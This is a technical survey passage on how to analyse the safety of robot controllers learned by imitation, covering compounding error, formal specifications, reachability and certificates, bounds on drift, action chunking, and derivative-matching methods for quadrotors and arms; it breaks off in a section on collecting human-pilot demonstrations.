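# Safety analysis of robot controllers learned from demonstrations or labelled data

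## Learned controllers and the safety claims made about them

A robot controller is the software that turns readings of a robot's situation into commands for its motors, usually many times a second. For most of the history of robotics, engineers wrote controllers by hand, as formulas with a few adjustable constants. Many controllers are now neural networks, which are functions with thousands or sometimes billions of adjustable numbers that a training procedure fits to data. Training on recordings of a skilled human or another controller is called imitation learning. Safety analysis means showing that a robot running such a network will avoid unsafe situations, or judging whether someone else has shown it.

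### The controller inside its loop

The state x(t) is a list of numbers that captures everything about the robot that matters for its motion over the next instant, such as position and speed. The command u(t) is what the controller sends out: a motor speed, a steering angle, a force. The dynamics f give the next state, x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)), and the controller π (in much of the literature, the "policy") gives the command, u(t) = π(x(t)). Substituting one into the other gives

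x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t))).

The controller π and the system dynamics f form a closed loop, and safety is a property of the whole loop. A network that flies one drone well may crash a heavier one, because f has changed even though π has not. Each output of the controller also partly determines its next input, and most of the difficulties in this subject start from that dependence.

*Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection* (2025) gives the simplest definition of safety for such a loop. The robot must stay out of a failure set, the states where some function l(x) is zero or negative. For a robot moving among obstacles, l(x) can be the distance to the nearest one.

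An imitating controller learns to copy an expert, written π*. The expert may be a human pilot, but it is often another program, such as model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly optimises the next few seconds of motion and can be too slow to run on the robot's own computer. A demonstration is a recorded run of the expert that pairs each state x with the expert's command. Behaviour cloning uses only these recordings, without further input from the expert, to train a network π so that π(x) is as close as possible, on average over the recorded pairs, to the expert's command at x.

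A controller can be learned from very little data. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) trains a network to control a simulated seed-like glider that steers by shifting its centre of mass. The expert it imitates is a PID controller, a standard formula that responds to the present error, its accumulated past and its rate of change. The researchers tuned this controller by hand until it followed a sloping line from a range of starting heights. They then ran nine simulations, recorded 24 commands in each, and fitted a network with layers of six, four and one units to the 216 examples. *Learning to control from expert demonstrations* (2022) used ten expert solutions, one of them the trivial case of staying at rest, to build a controller for a nine-variable model of a small drone. This controller then flew the real drone.

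Other systems learn to predict labels and leave the commands to a hand-written controller. PULP-Dronet, a network small enough to run aboard a palm-sized drone, predicts a steering angle and a probability of collision from a camera image. *Improving Autonomous Nano-drones Performance via Automated End-to-End Optimization and Deployment of DNNs* (2026) trained a version of it on about 39,100 images labelled only with steering angles and 32,200 labelled only with collision probabilities. The steering images come from a dataset for self-driving cars and the collision images from the Zürich bicycle dataset, according to *An Open Source and Open Hardware Deep Learning-powered Visual Navigation Engine* (2019). After some smoothing, the predicted steering sets how fast the drone turns and the collision probability sets how fast it flies forward. In *NanoCockpit* (2026), the label is another drone's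 position. The network estimates this position, and a separate velocity controller uses the estimate to stay 0.8 m away from that drone.

With behaviour cloning, a safety analyst can compare the robot's path with the expert's. With predicted labels, there may be no expert path to compare with, as when a drone's predictor is trained on a car dataset. The analyst then has to ask how wrong the prediction can get and how much error the hand-written part of the controller can tolerate.

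### The quadrotor

A quadrotor is a small helicopter with four fixed rotors. *Progressive Optimal Path Sampling for Closed-Loop Optimal Control Design* (2022) describes its state with twelve variables: three each for position, velocity, attitude (the roll, pitch and yaw angles) and body rates (how fast the vehicle rotates about each of its own axes). The four commands are total thrust and a torque about each axis, which together determine the thrust of each rotor. The review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) notes that the vehicle is underactuated, because it has only four commands for six directions of motion. A quadrotor therefore cannot move sideways without first tilting.

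*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly competition for tools that prove properties of closed loops with neural network controllers. One of the competition's twelve benchmark problems is a quadrotor, which does not level itself after tilting. In the benchmark's equations of motion, the roll acceleration depends on the roll torque and the other two body rates, but not on the roll angle. A quadrotor with a slight roll rate therefore keeps rolling until a command stops it, and a tilted one slides away and sinks because part of its thrust points sideways.

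Without feedback, a real vehicle can diverge quickly. In *Open Loop System Identification of a Micro Quadrotor Helicopter*, Miller (2011) studied a 70-gram quadrotor that nobody could fly without some feedback. Miller reduced the feedback as far as a pilot could manage, recorded the motion, and subtracted the feedback's contribution mathematically. The remaining roll oscillation grows as e^(2.02t), so a disturbance doubles in about 0.34 seconds. The estimated growth in pitch was faster, though Miller considered it uncertain.

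Conventional flight software deals with this through nested loops. In PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, the loops are arranged as follows, according to its *Controller Diagrams*. A position controller commands a velocity, a velocity controller commands an acceleration, and the software converts that into a thrust and an attitude. An attitude controller then commands body rates, and a PID controller at the lowest level tracks them. The inner attitude loop runs about 1,000 times a second on the robots described in IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine (2010). Attitude and angular velocity are the estimates that matter most for flight, according to a later article in the same magazine (2012).

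A learned controller can replace any part of this stack. Networks that output waypoints may run at only 5 to 10 updates a second. At five, a roll error on Miller's vehicle would grow by half between commands, which is one good reason to leave the lowest loop to a conventional controller. *A Benchmark Comparison of Learned Control Policies for Agile Quadrotor Flight* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza, 2022) gives another. It compares networks that command velocities, thrust and body rates, or each rotor directly. These networks learned by trial and error in simulation, but the comparison also applies to networks that copy an expert. Thrust and body-rate commands transferred from simulation to a real vehicle better than direct rotor commands did, and allowed much more agile flight than velocity commands. The low-level loop that carries out thrust and body-rate commands needs only an inertial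 sensor, which every quadrotor has.

Keeping a conventional inner loop changes what f stands for, because the learned part now acts on the vehicle together with its attitude controller. Any claim about the learned part therefore assumes that the attitude controller works as intended.

### Why a small test error is not a safety result

The usual check on a trained network is to measure its error on data held back from training. For a cloned controller, this error is the average gap between π(x) and π*(x) over states that the *expert* visited, but in use the robot visits the states that π leads it to. These states are the same only while the learned controller keeps to the expert's path, which is what needs to be shown. Small errors in the commands can carry the robot to unfamiliar states where the errors are larger, which is called compounding error.

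*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) shows that error on held-out demonstrations can be a very poor predictor of success on a real robot. The task was to pick up a green ball with a low-cost robot arm and drop it in a basket. Cowling scored four kinds of learned controller on 25 held-out demonstrations and compared the scores with the results of 930 rollouts on the real arm. A version of Diffusion Policy, a popular method that produces a short sequence of movements by removing noise from random numbers, had the lowest held-out error in the study but succeeded in only 3 of its 110 rollouts. In 96 percent of those 110 rollouts, the arm never left its rest pose.

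No held-out demonstration could have revealed this failure, because the human demonstrator always went on to move. Holding still even raised the held-out scores slightly, because it was correct during the moment of stillness at the start of the demonstrations. When Cowling removed these idle openings from the training data, success in matched comparisons rose from 2 of 40 rollouts to 34 of 70, a change that nothing in the held-out scores had predicted.

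This evidence is limited to one task on one arm, tested in dimmer light than the demonstrations. Cowling also measured the methods' errors over prediction windows of different lengths, which explains part of the reversed ranking. But SmolVLA and π0.5 shared the same window, and after 200 demonstrations their errors were nearly equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, while SmolVLA succeeded in 38 percent of trials and π0.5 in 73 percent.

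Checking robustness on recorded data has the same weakness. *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (2026) measured, for 16 diffusion-based controllers, how strongly the commands changed in response to an error in the perceived position of an object. The controllers that reacted least, and so looked most robust, failed most in closed loop, even when every reading was perfect (the rank correlation between reaction and success was 0.93). A plausible explanation is that these controllers rely on the arm's own joint positions, so they respond little to false readings of the object and too little to true ones.

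Held-out error is still decent evidence that a network has learned something from its data, but a safety claim needs evidence about the states the robot will reach. Across the 50 controllers in *WorldToken* (2026), lower error generally went with higher success. Cowling found the same within each method, although in those comparisons error predicted success no better than the number of demonstrations did.

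### Writing a claim that someone can check

In *To Do or Not to Do*, Ahmed, Akash and Begum (2026) observe that imitation-learning research has no universal definition of safety and has mostly reported task success, meaning how often the robot finished the job, regardless of how. They attribute this partly to the difficulty of specifying constraints. People want to teach these robots all sorts of tasks, so nobody can list the constraints in advance, and the constraints depend on context. A spilled jar of liquid is a serious hazard in an older person's home but may be a minor one in a factory. Most of the classical theory also requires a model of the dynamics, which a few noisy demonstrations do not provide.

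So whoever makes a claim has to spell it out. A checkable claim fixes the closed loop it is about, the set of starts, the disturbances, the time horizon, the states to avoid and the states to reach. The benchmark quadrotor of Sasaki and colleagues has to climb to a height of about one metre and hold it. Sorted under those headings, their specification comes to this:

- Closed loop: the twelve-state equations with a mass of 1.4 kg, and a network with three hidden layers of 64 units that sets the thrust and the roll and pitch torques every 0.1 s.
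- Starts: each position coordinate (in metres) and each velocity (in metres per second) anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4; all angles and body rates exactly zero.
- Disturbances: none.
- Horizon: 5 s, or 50 control steps.
- States to avoid: none.
- States to reach: altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 m, and remain there.

The claim doesn't cover wind or starts with even a slight tilt. Tilt reduces lift. At 20 degrees, a quadrotor with just enough thrust to hover loses 6 percent of its lift and would sink from the middle of the band through the bottom in about 0.45 s unless the controller added thrust. The claim also doesn't specify when the altitude must enter the band, so on the most lenient reading, a vehicle that first enters at the five-second mark complies.

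Signal temporal logic is a notation that removes this kind of ambiguity. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, give its parts: conditions that compare some quantity computed from the state with a threshold, the ordinary "and", "or" and "not", and operators for time. □[a,b] means "always between times a and b", ◇[a,b] means "at some moment between a and b", and a third operator, "until", requires one condition to hold up to the moment another becomes true. With a deadline of three seconds and a floor at −0.8 m, both chosen here for illustration, the altitude claim becomes

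□[3,5] (0.94 ≤ altitude ≤ 1.06) and □[0,5] (altitude ≥ −0.8).

The part of the formula with the band specifies what to reach, and the part with the floor specifies what to avoid. The logic also assigns each run a number, its robustness, that measures by how much the run satisfies or violates the formula. If the altitude after the deadline strays only as far as 0.97 m, the robustness of the band part is 0.03 m. If it dips to 0.92 m, the robustness is −0.02 m.

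A safety claim should also include details that look like implementation, such as how often the controller's command changes. One of the competition's problems is a pendulum with a behaviour-cloned controller. Three tools proved that the controller meets its specification when the command changes every 0.05 s. A fourth tool, which can only treat the command as changing continuously, found an initial state from which the same network fails.

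### Four strengths of claim

Papers can support the same safety claim with very different kinds of evidence, and they use words like "safe" and "guarantee" whichever kind they have.

A claim about every starting state in a set, up to a fixed time, requires a proof. The standard method computes an over-approximation of the reachable set, which is certain to contain every state the closed loop can be in at each moment. If this over-approximation lies inside the altitude band from the deadline on, the claim holds for infinitely many starting states. If it extends outside the band, the result is inconclusive, since the excess may come from the approximation. On the benchmark quadrotor, two tools succeeded and a third was too imprecise. The method requires equations for f, a controller that acts on the state (or on something computed from it by a known formula), and a small network. The competition's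 networks have at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and twelve inputs. A camera image, by contrast, has many thousands of pixels, and nobody has an exact equation for what a camera will record. The proof also applies only to the equations used, and a real vehicle with a worn rotor follows slightly different ones.

Proving safety for all time requires a certificate, which is a function V of the state with a property that can be checked state by state, without following any run. Suppose V(f(x, π(x))) ≤ V(x) at every state where V(x) ≤ c. Then a run that starts in the region V ≤ c never leaves it, because no step can increase V. If the region contains no failure state, the robot is safe forever. Lyapunov functions are certificates that prove a system settles down, barrier functions prove that it never enters a forbidden region, and contraction metrics prove that neighbouring runs converge.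 Like reachability, they all need a model and access to the state, but someone must also find the function and check it over a whole region.

The proof applies only inside the verified region. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) describes a controller for a ten-state quadrotor, trained together with its certificate. In simulations from 100 random starts, some runs left the verified region and the controller brought them back. That is encouraging, but it was only observed in simulation, and the certificate does not cover those runs once they leave the region.

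For almost any robot, repeated trials can support a weaker kind of claim, a probability with a confidence level. An example is "at least 95 percent of flights from starts drawn in this way stay within the band, with 99 percent confidence". The confidence describes the method, which would produce a false bound in at most one of every hundred uses on average. Such a claim does not require equations, access to the state or a small network, but it does require enough independent trials of one unchanging controller. Cowling estimates that ten rollouts, a common number on real hardware, leave an uncertainty of about 15 percentage points either way.

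The probability also applies only to the conditions of the trials. In a side experiment with brighter light, the Diffusion Policy that hardly ever moved started moving in 16 of 50 rollouts, compared with 2 of 50 in dim light. Random trials differ from a deliberate search for failures, which Manganaris and colleagues call falsification. One failing run refutes a claim about all starting states, but a search that finds no failures does not prove the claim. In the competition, a single simulation from a corner of the permitted set refuted such a claim for a behaviour-cloned airplane controller.

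The weakest claim is that a monitor will notice when failure is likely while the robot runs, and that something will then step in. This claim does not cover how often the controller gets into difficulty. It requires a signal that is available during operation and precedes failure, a fallback that works, and enough time for the fallback to act. On a vehicle like Miller's, where a roll error doubles in a third of a second, having enough time may be the hardest requirement to meet.

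The "execution guarantee" that Ahmed and colleagues propose is close to this kind, though its name suggests something stronger. They map the region in which a robot arm's camera can still see the goal and the view resembles the training data of the learned controller's vision network, and they add a recovery controller that keeps the arm inside. Within that region, they guarantee only the controller's own best success rate. In their tests on a real arm in an uncluttered scene, recovery raised the success of Diffusion Policy from about two thirds of rollouts to about 85 percent. Their argument also assumes that the robot can move in any direction from wherever it is. This is roughly true of an arm but not of a quadrotor, which has to tilt before it can move sideways.

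## How far a learned controller can drift from its expert

On-expert error is the learned controller's error on states the expert visits, which held-out demonstrations measure. Trajectory error is how far the robot's path under the learned controller departs from its path under the expert. Safety depends on the trajectory error. For example, if the expert keeps a drone at least half a metre from every wall and the trajectory error never exceeds 0.2 m, the drone cannot hit a wall under the learned controller. The difficulty is showing that a small on-expert error implies a small trajectory error.

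### Two copies with the same test error

In a simple example, a robot's state is a single number x, its distance in metres from a line it should follow, and its dynamics are x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t). The expert commands u = −0.1x, which removes a tenth of any deviation at each step. Every demonstration starts on the line and stays there, so the data consist of the pair x = 0, u = 0 repeated many times.

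Suppose training could produce either of two controllers. Copy A commands u = −0.1x + 0.02, and copy B commands u = 0.05x + 0.02. At x = 0 both command 0.02 where the expert commands 0, so their on-expert errors are equal. In closed loop they give

copy A: x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + 0.02

copy B: x(t+1) = 1.05x(t) + 0.02.

If each step multiplies the existing deviation by a and adds 0.02 m, the drift after t steps is 0.02(a^t − 1)/(a − 1) m. Copy A's drift approaches but never exceeds 0.2 m. Copy B's drift is 0.25 m after 10 steps, 4.2 m after 50 and about 52 m after 100. Halving the command error would halve copy A's drift but only delay copy B's by about 14 steps.

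The copies differ only in slope, and demonstrations that never leave the line contain no information about slope.

For a general robot, write x̂ for the state under the learned controller π and x* for the state under the expert π*. One step later, the gap between them is

[f(x̂, π(x̂)) − f(x*, π(x*))] + [f(x*, π(x*)) − f(x*, π*(x*))].

The right-hand bracket comes from the learned controller's command error on the expert's path. The left-hand bracket is how the learned closed loop changes an existing gap. One can also split the gap so that the *expert's* closed loop carries it forward, but the remaining command error is then the one at x̂, where there are no demonstrations. So a bound on drift needs either a stable learned loop or some knowledge of the learned commands away from the expert's path.

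### Incremental stability

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, build their analysis on a strong form of stability that compares pairs of runs. A system is exponentially incrementally stable if there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ between 0 and 1 such that any two runs, x with commands u and x′ with commands u′, satisfy

‖x(t) − x′(t)‖ ≤ Cρ^(t−1) ‖x(1) − x′(1)‖ + C Σ ρ^(t−1−k) ‖u(k) − u′(k)‖,

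where the sum runs over the steps k from 1 to t−1 and the double bars measure the length of a vector. The effect of different starts fades, and so does the effect of each difference in commands. The constant ρ sets how fast they fade, and C allows for some temporary growth first.

If the two runs start together and their commands never differ by more than ε, the sum is a geometric series and the gap stays below Cε/(1 − ρ) for all time. With C = 1, ρ = 0.9 and ε = 0.02, this bound is 0.2, which is the limit for copy A.

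It matters whether the property holds for the robot without feedback (open-loop stability), the robot with the expert, or the robot with the learned controller. In the last two cases, u and u′ stand for disturbances added to the controller's commands. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the robot with the learned controller has the property, and the cost changes no faster than the state and command do, then the extra cost of using the learned controller is at most C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ) times its error on the states the expert visits, with both summed over the run. Here L is the learned controller's Lipschitz constant, the most its command can change per unit change of state. With C = 1, ρ = 0.9 and L = 1, the factor is 30, however long the run lasts.

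Good demonstrations are evidence only of how the system behaves under the expert's control. Copy B shows that a learned controller can match a stable expert on every recorded state and still be unstable.

### Why continuous commands are harder than discrete ones

Earlier theory was more optimistic because it dealt with discrete actions, such as moves on a chessboard or words in a text. Suppose a copy of the expert picks a wrong move with probability p at each step of the expert's path. Over a horizon of H steps, it leaves the path with probability at most Hp. If each step costs at most 1, leaving the path costs at most H, so the expected extra cost is at most H²p. Simchowitz and colleagues recount that Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that error grows at most polynomially in this setting. Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that a suitable training loss can sometimes remove the dependence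 on the horizon.

These results require the copy to match the expert's action exactly most of the time, which almost never happens with a continuous command such as thrust. For example, a learner that sees n exact samples of a function on the interval from 0 to 1, with slope never above 1, can reduce its average error to about 1/n, but in the worst case its chance of predicting a new value exactly is still zero. Rounding the commands to a grid makes exact matches possible, but the rounding error can then compound exponentially.

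### What demonstrations alone cannot guarantee

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that exponential growth can occur even when everything about the robot and the expert looks benign. They construct a family of problems in which the dynamics are smooth and open-loop stable, and the expert is smooth, deterministic and also stable in closed loop. From n demonstrations, a learner can reach an on-expert error of the order of some small ε_n. Yet for any learning method that returns a "simple" controller, at least one problem in the family gives an expected extra cost of at least a constant times

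1.05^H ε_n,

up to a ceiling that depends on how steep and how curved the controller may be. A simple controller computes its command smoothly from the current state, and may add random noise whose distribution is the same everywhere. Over 100 steps, 1.05^H multiplies the error by about 131. The result covers behaviour cloning, methods that infer the expert's goals, and reinforcement learning from recorded data, as long as the learner has no further contact with the robot or the expert.

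If the dynamics may be unstable without feedback, the bound becomes 2^H ε_n, again up to a ceiling. It then holds for every non-interactive method, including methods that return controllers with memory or elaborate randomness. At that rate, an error of one millionth grows to order one in 20 steps.

This theorem rules out a general guarantee from demonstrations alone, but it does not predict that a particular cloned quadrotor controller will diverge, even though a bare quadrotor is unstable without feedback. The theorem concerns the worst problem in a family, and with d state variables it covers horizons only up to ½e^(d/8) steps. For a quadrotor's twelve variables that is two steps, and a horizon of 100 steps needs 43 variables. Simchowitz and colleagues also note that several strategies avoid exponential growth in a certain unstable system with one state variable.

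The proof for stable systems rests on two systems that no learner can tell apart from the demonstrations. With one choice of the free constant in the construction, they are

system 1: x₁ → 1.4x₁ + 0.6x₂ + u₁, x₂ → −0.6x₁ + 0.2x₂ + u₂

system 2: x₁ → −0.9x₁ + 0.6x₂ + u₁, x₂ → 0.2x₂ + u₂.

Both systems settle if the commands are zero. The expert for system 1 commands u₁ = −1.4x₁ − 0.6x₂ and u₂ = 0.6x₁. The expert for system 2 commands u₁ = 0.9x₁ − 0.6x₂ and u₂ = 0. In both cases, the closed loop takes x₁ to zero in one step and shrinks x₂ to a fifth of its value at each step.

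If these demonstrations start with x₁ = 0, x₁ stays at zero, both experts command u₁ = −0.6x₂ and u₂ = 0, and the recordings are identical. A linear controller that matches them must command u₁ = ax₁ − 0.6x₂, but the data don't determine a. Each step multiplies a small deviation in x₁ by 1.4 + a in system 1 and by a − 0.9 in system 2. The deviation shrinks in system 1 only if a is below −0.4, and in system 2 only if a is above −0.1, so no single a works for both. The best compromise, a = −0.25, makes deviations grow by 15 percent a step in both systems.

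Commanding zero would be safe in either system but would not copy the expert. The small initial deviation that then grows comes from a separate region of the state space, where the learner can only estimate the curve that the expert's command follows.

The argument for the bound also assumes that the learner does not know the dynamics. Someone who knew them could avoid the bound by discarding every controller that fails to stabilise the system, although the search might take impractically long. This matters for a quadrotor, whose equations engineers know fairly well, and it is one reason to look for Lyapunov functions and other certificates.

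Demonstrations that cover a wider range of states also limit drift. If the expert's loop is stable and its states are sufficiently spread out at every step after the first, the error of plain behaviour cloning grows only in proportion to the horizon, provided its error on the expert's states is small enough. The spread helps because a smooth copy that is accurate throughout a neighbourhood must have nearly the expert's slope there. Noise injection can provide this spread by deliberately disturbing the expert during recording. The bound does not cover interactive methods such as DAgger, because the expert also labels states that the learned controller reaches.

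The remaining option is a controller that is not simple. Simchowitz and colleagues simulated their hard system and found that error on held-out data fell during training while drift in closed loop rose. Sending zero commands or random noise produced larger errors at first but eventually did better than every learned controller. Diffusion Policy drifted less than ordinary behaviour cloning, and executing its commands in blocks of four or eight reduced the drift further.

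### Action chunking

Executing commands in blocks is known as action chunking. The controller looks at the state once and outputs the next ℓ commands, and the robot carries them out without looking again. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that this can prevent exponential growth. Their theorem has two main conditions. The robot must be open-loop stable, with constants C and ρ. Each chunk must also consist of the commands that some controller would give while steering some simulated model, and that controller and model must form a stable loop. The model need not resemble the real robot. If ℓ is greater than a threshold of the form

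log(polynomial in L and C) / log(1/ρ),

the trajectory error is at most a constant times the on-expert error, and the constant does not depend on the length of the run.

Following two runs through one chunk shows roughly why. Suppose they begin a distance δ apart. The simulated loop is stable, so the commands in the two chunks differ by at most LCδ at first, and by less and less after that. The real robot, which is also stable, forgets both the initial gap and these differences. Putting the two decays together, the gap at the end of the chunk is at most

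(Cρ^ℓ + C²Lℓρ^(ℓ−1)) δ.

If the chunk is long enough, the bracketed expression is below 1 and every chunk brings the runs closer together. With C = L = 1, this rough estimate gives a minimum chunk length of 3 commands if ρ = 0.5 and 35 if ρ = 0.9. Zhang and colleagues describe the necessary chunks as short. The minimum length does grow slowly with C and L, but it rises steeply as ρ approaches 1.

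The robot has to execute the chunk without looking again. If it predicts 16 commands but recomputes after executing one, each command depends only on the current state, and the lower bound for simple controllers still applies. Zhang and colleagues tested this on "tool hang", a simulated robot-arm task that needs a high-precision insertion. They trained networks on 100 runs of a deterministic computed expert, with full access to the simulator's state, so neither human quirks nor missing information could explain the results. They varied how many commands the networks predicted and how many of those the arm executed before looking again. Executing slightly longer chunks raised the success rate drastically, while prediction length had only a limited effect.

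Many robot arms are open-loop stable because of their low-level controllers. If the learned part commands a target position, a conventional controller pulls the arm towards that target from wherever it is, so differences between runs shrink. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot without such a controller, chunking badly hurt performance.

A quadrotor with no inner control loop also lacks the property. A chunk of eight commands at 10 commands a second lasts 0.8 s, and in that time a roll error on Miller's vehicle would grow fivefold. A conventional inner loop removes this instability, but whether differences then fade depends on what the learned part commands. With body-rate commands, a tilt error persists, so errors in speed and position grow. With velocity commands, two drones that start a metre apart and receive the same commands stay a metre apart. Only position commands make the difference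 disappear. The chunking theorem therefore does not cover the thrust and body-rate commands that Kaufmann and colleagues recommended for agile flight.

The stability assumption is doubtful even for arms. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, tested it on 12 simulated manipulation tasks. He added a small error to one command, replayed the remaining recorded commands unchanged, and fitted an exponential to the gap between the disturbed and undisturbed runs. A state counted as stable if the fitted gap at least halved over 24 steps and as unstable if it at least doubled, provided the trend was statistically clear. In the tool-hang demonstrations, 1.4 percent of states were stable, 31.3 percent were unstable, and the rest were neither. The gap also rarely shrank when the learned controller recomputed its command at every step.

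These measurements do not quite refute the assumption. The constant C allows for temporary growth, and most of the growth Goyal measured came in the first few steps, after which the gap tended to level off. A slow decay of 2 percent a step would also have counted as "neither". But the theorem requires the gap to fade eventually. If it faded by 2 percent a step, then by the rough estimate above the chunks would have to be about 280 commands long, and the controllers in Goyal's tests produced at most 24 commands at a time.

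*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) explains the benefit of chunking without assuming that gaps fade. It assumes only that neither the dynamics nor the controller magnifies a gap by itself. A gap d in the state still reaches the next state both directly and through the command, so it can double at every step and grow by a factor of 2^H over a run of H steps. If the commands in a chunk of k steps instead depend on an observation from the start of the chunk, each command adds at most d. The gap after the chunk is then at most (k + 1)d, and the growth factor over the whole run is at most (k + 1)^(H/k). For 100 steps in chunks of ten, this lowers the factor from about 10^30 to about 10^10, which is still useless as a safety guarantee.

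The same bound holds for a *delayed* controller, which computes a fresh command at every step from an observation k steps old. In this account, chunking helps because older observations come from before most of the drift. Lazzati and colleagues compared the success rates of the different kinds of controller on Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks, and on tool hang with human demonstrations:

| Controller | Libero-90 | Tool hang |
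|---|---|---|
| Single step | 68.9% | 28.0% |
| Chunked | 89.2% | 75.2% |
| Delayed | 94.0% | 51.6% |
| Chunked network run with random delays | 93.6% | 71.8% |

On Libero-90, a delay alone did better than chunking, but on tool hang it recovered only half of the gain from chunking. Lazzati and colleagues attribute most of the rest to an effect like averaging over several models, because a chunked network learns to predict each command from many earlier observations. Human demonstrators also pause, for instance before pulling a drawer, and a controller that receives only the current state has no record of how long it has waited.

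Both explanations may be partly right, since the tool-hang experiment of Zhang and colleagues had no human demonstrator. In a safety argument, though, chunking's success on a task is poor evidence that the robot is open-loop stable, so anyone who wants to use the theorem has to establish that stability separately.

### Matching the expert's slope

Copy B failed because it had the wrong slope. Taylor series imitation learning, which Pfrommer and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains a network to match the derivatives of the expert's commands as well as the commands themselves. With Δ(x) = π(x) − π*(x), the loss for one demonstration in the first-order version is

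max ‖Δ(x)‖ + max ‖∂Δ/∂x‖,

where each maximum is over the recorded states. Taking the maximum penalises the worst moment of the demonstration, which an average could hide.

The method uses the expert's stable loop to calculate how the gap between copy and expert changes over time, and treats the copy's errors as disturbances to that loop. The main unknown is then the size of those errors off the expert's path, which the derivative helps to bound. At a distance d from the path, the command error is roughly the error on the path plus the slope error times d. In the line-following example, a slope error s gives d(t+1) = (0.9 + s)d(t) + 0.02, so the drift levels off at 0.02/(0.1 − s) as long as s is below 0.1. Copy A has s = 0, so its drift levels off at 0.2 m. A slope error of 0.05 would double that to 0.4 m. Copy B's slope error of 0.15 is above the limit, so its drift would not level off.

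Derivatives would also distinguish the two otherwise indistinguishable systems, because near zero one expert changes u₁ by −1.4 per unit of x₁ and the other by +0.9. Ordinary demonstrations do not contain derivatives. They can be computed when the expert is a differentiable formula, but a human pilot cannot supply them. Under model predictive control, they may not exist at some states, because the commands need not change smoothly with the state.

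Matching slopes deals with copying errors, but wind and modelling errors also push a robot off the expert's path. Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, add an adaptive controller to handle these. It predicts the state from a model, compares the prediction with the measured state, treats the difference as the effect of a disturbance, and adds a smoothed correction to the learned command. The distance between the real robot and the expert's path in the model is then at most the sum of two gaps:

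- the gap between the learned controller and the expert, both running in the model
- the gap between the real robot, with the adaptive controller, and the learned controller running in the model.

Gahlawat and colleagues bound the copying gap and the disturbance gap separately. The bound on the copying gap shrinks roughly as (log n)/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. It may also grow in proportion to 1/δ, where δ is the allowed probability that the bound fails, so lowering δ from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 can loosen the bound a hundredfold. The bound on the disturbance gap does not depend on the number of demonstrations.

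The sum is a guarantee only under demanding assumptions. The expert must make neighbouring runs of the model converge everywhere, at a known rate, and the designer must know limits on the size of the unmodelled effects. The adaptive controller also requires the *learned* loop to converge. Gahlawat and colleagues argue that smoothness lets them account for the difference between the two loops in their design, but they do not give the details. They also need runs of the learned controller in the model to stay within statistical limits. Training does not ensure this, so their combined bound compares the robot only with the expert's runs in the training set, not with runs from new starting points. They tested the method on a simulated system with four state variables, using 20 training demonstrations and 100 test runs. With disturbances, the Taylor-trained controller alone became unstable, but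 adding the adaptive controller kept the gap bounded.

### A simulated drone near a boundary

A learned controller that stays close to its expert can still be unsafe if the expert operates at the edge of the safe region. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan (2026) study such a case with a simulated drone in *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning*. The learned planner is a network with two hidden layers of 32 units. Every 0.1 s it shifts the desired position and heading, and a conventional linear controller steers the twelve-state drone towards them. The expert planner guides the drone around a horizontal circle of radius 0.8, and the safe region is x ≤ 0.8 and y ≤ 0.8. The circle touches both limits, so even a perfect copy has no margin. The training data are 10 demonstrations of 150 points each.

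Aboudonia and Hovakimyan change the Taylor loss in two ways. First, they train the network to match the expert under the worst probability distribution of states within a distance ρ_L of each recorded state, where ρ_L should cover how far real runs stray from the model. Nobody recorded the expert's commands at these nearby states, so they use a Taylor approximation. Second, they add a penalty when the model's predicted next state comes too close to a limit. For this safe region, the required margin is ρ_L√(2/δ_s), where δ_s is the allowed probability of crossing a limit. If δ_s is 5 percent, the margin is 6.3 times ρ_L. With ρ_L = 0.05, the predicted position would have to stay 0.32 inside each limit, which is a large margin for a circle of radius 0.8.

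In the simulations, the ordinary Taylor-trained planner followed the circle well without disturbances but strayed from it with them. Adding the adaptive controller brought the drone back towards the circle. The drone entered the unsafe region in all three cases. The planner trained with both changes, and run with the adaptive controller, followed the circle where there was room and turned inward near the limits, which kept the drone out of the unsafe region in the plotted runs.

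The certificate does not guarantee the value of ρ_L, which Aboudonia and Hovakimyan chose empirically. Training needs this value in advance, but a guaranteed value depends on how the trained planner and the vehicle behave together. Computing one also requires the learned loop to converge, a condition they say needs a more thorough analysis. The safety term is a penalty evaluated one step ahead from the recorded states, so a trained planner can still violate the limits in flight. The simulated vehicle is also easier to control than a real one. Its equations are linear, so tilting does not reduce lift, and the unknown force in the tests acts only through the channels that the planner commands, where the adaptive controller can counter it.

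## How demonstrations and labelled data have been collected

Every bound on drift depends on which states the training data cover and how accurate the commands are in those states. Coverage and accuracy depend on who or what acts as the expert, what the expert can see, how the camera moves, and which recordings the researchers keep.

### Human pilots

Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012), in *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, taught a small quadrotor to fly between trees by imitating a human pilot. They used a Parrot AR.Drone, a 420-gram commercial model whose own software keeps it stable and accepts velocity commands. It flew forward at a fixed speed and height, and the learned controller set only its left-right velocity. Its forward camera sent images of 320 × 240 pixels over Wi-Fi 10 to 15 times a second. Each training example paired the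 pilot's joystick command with features of one image (edges, textures and apparent motion), recent commands, the sideways drift and the change in heading.

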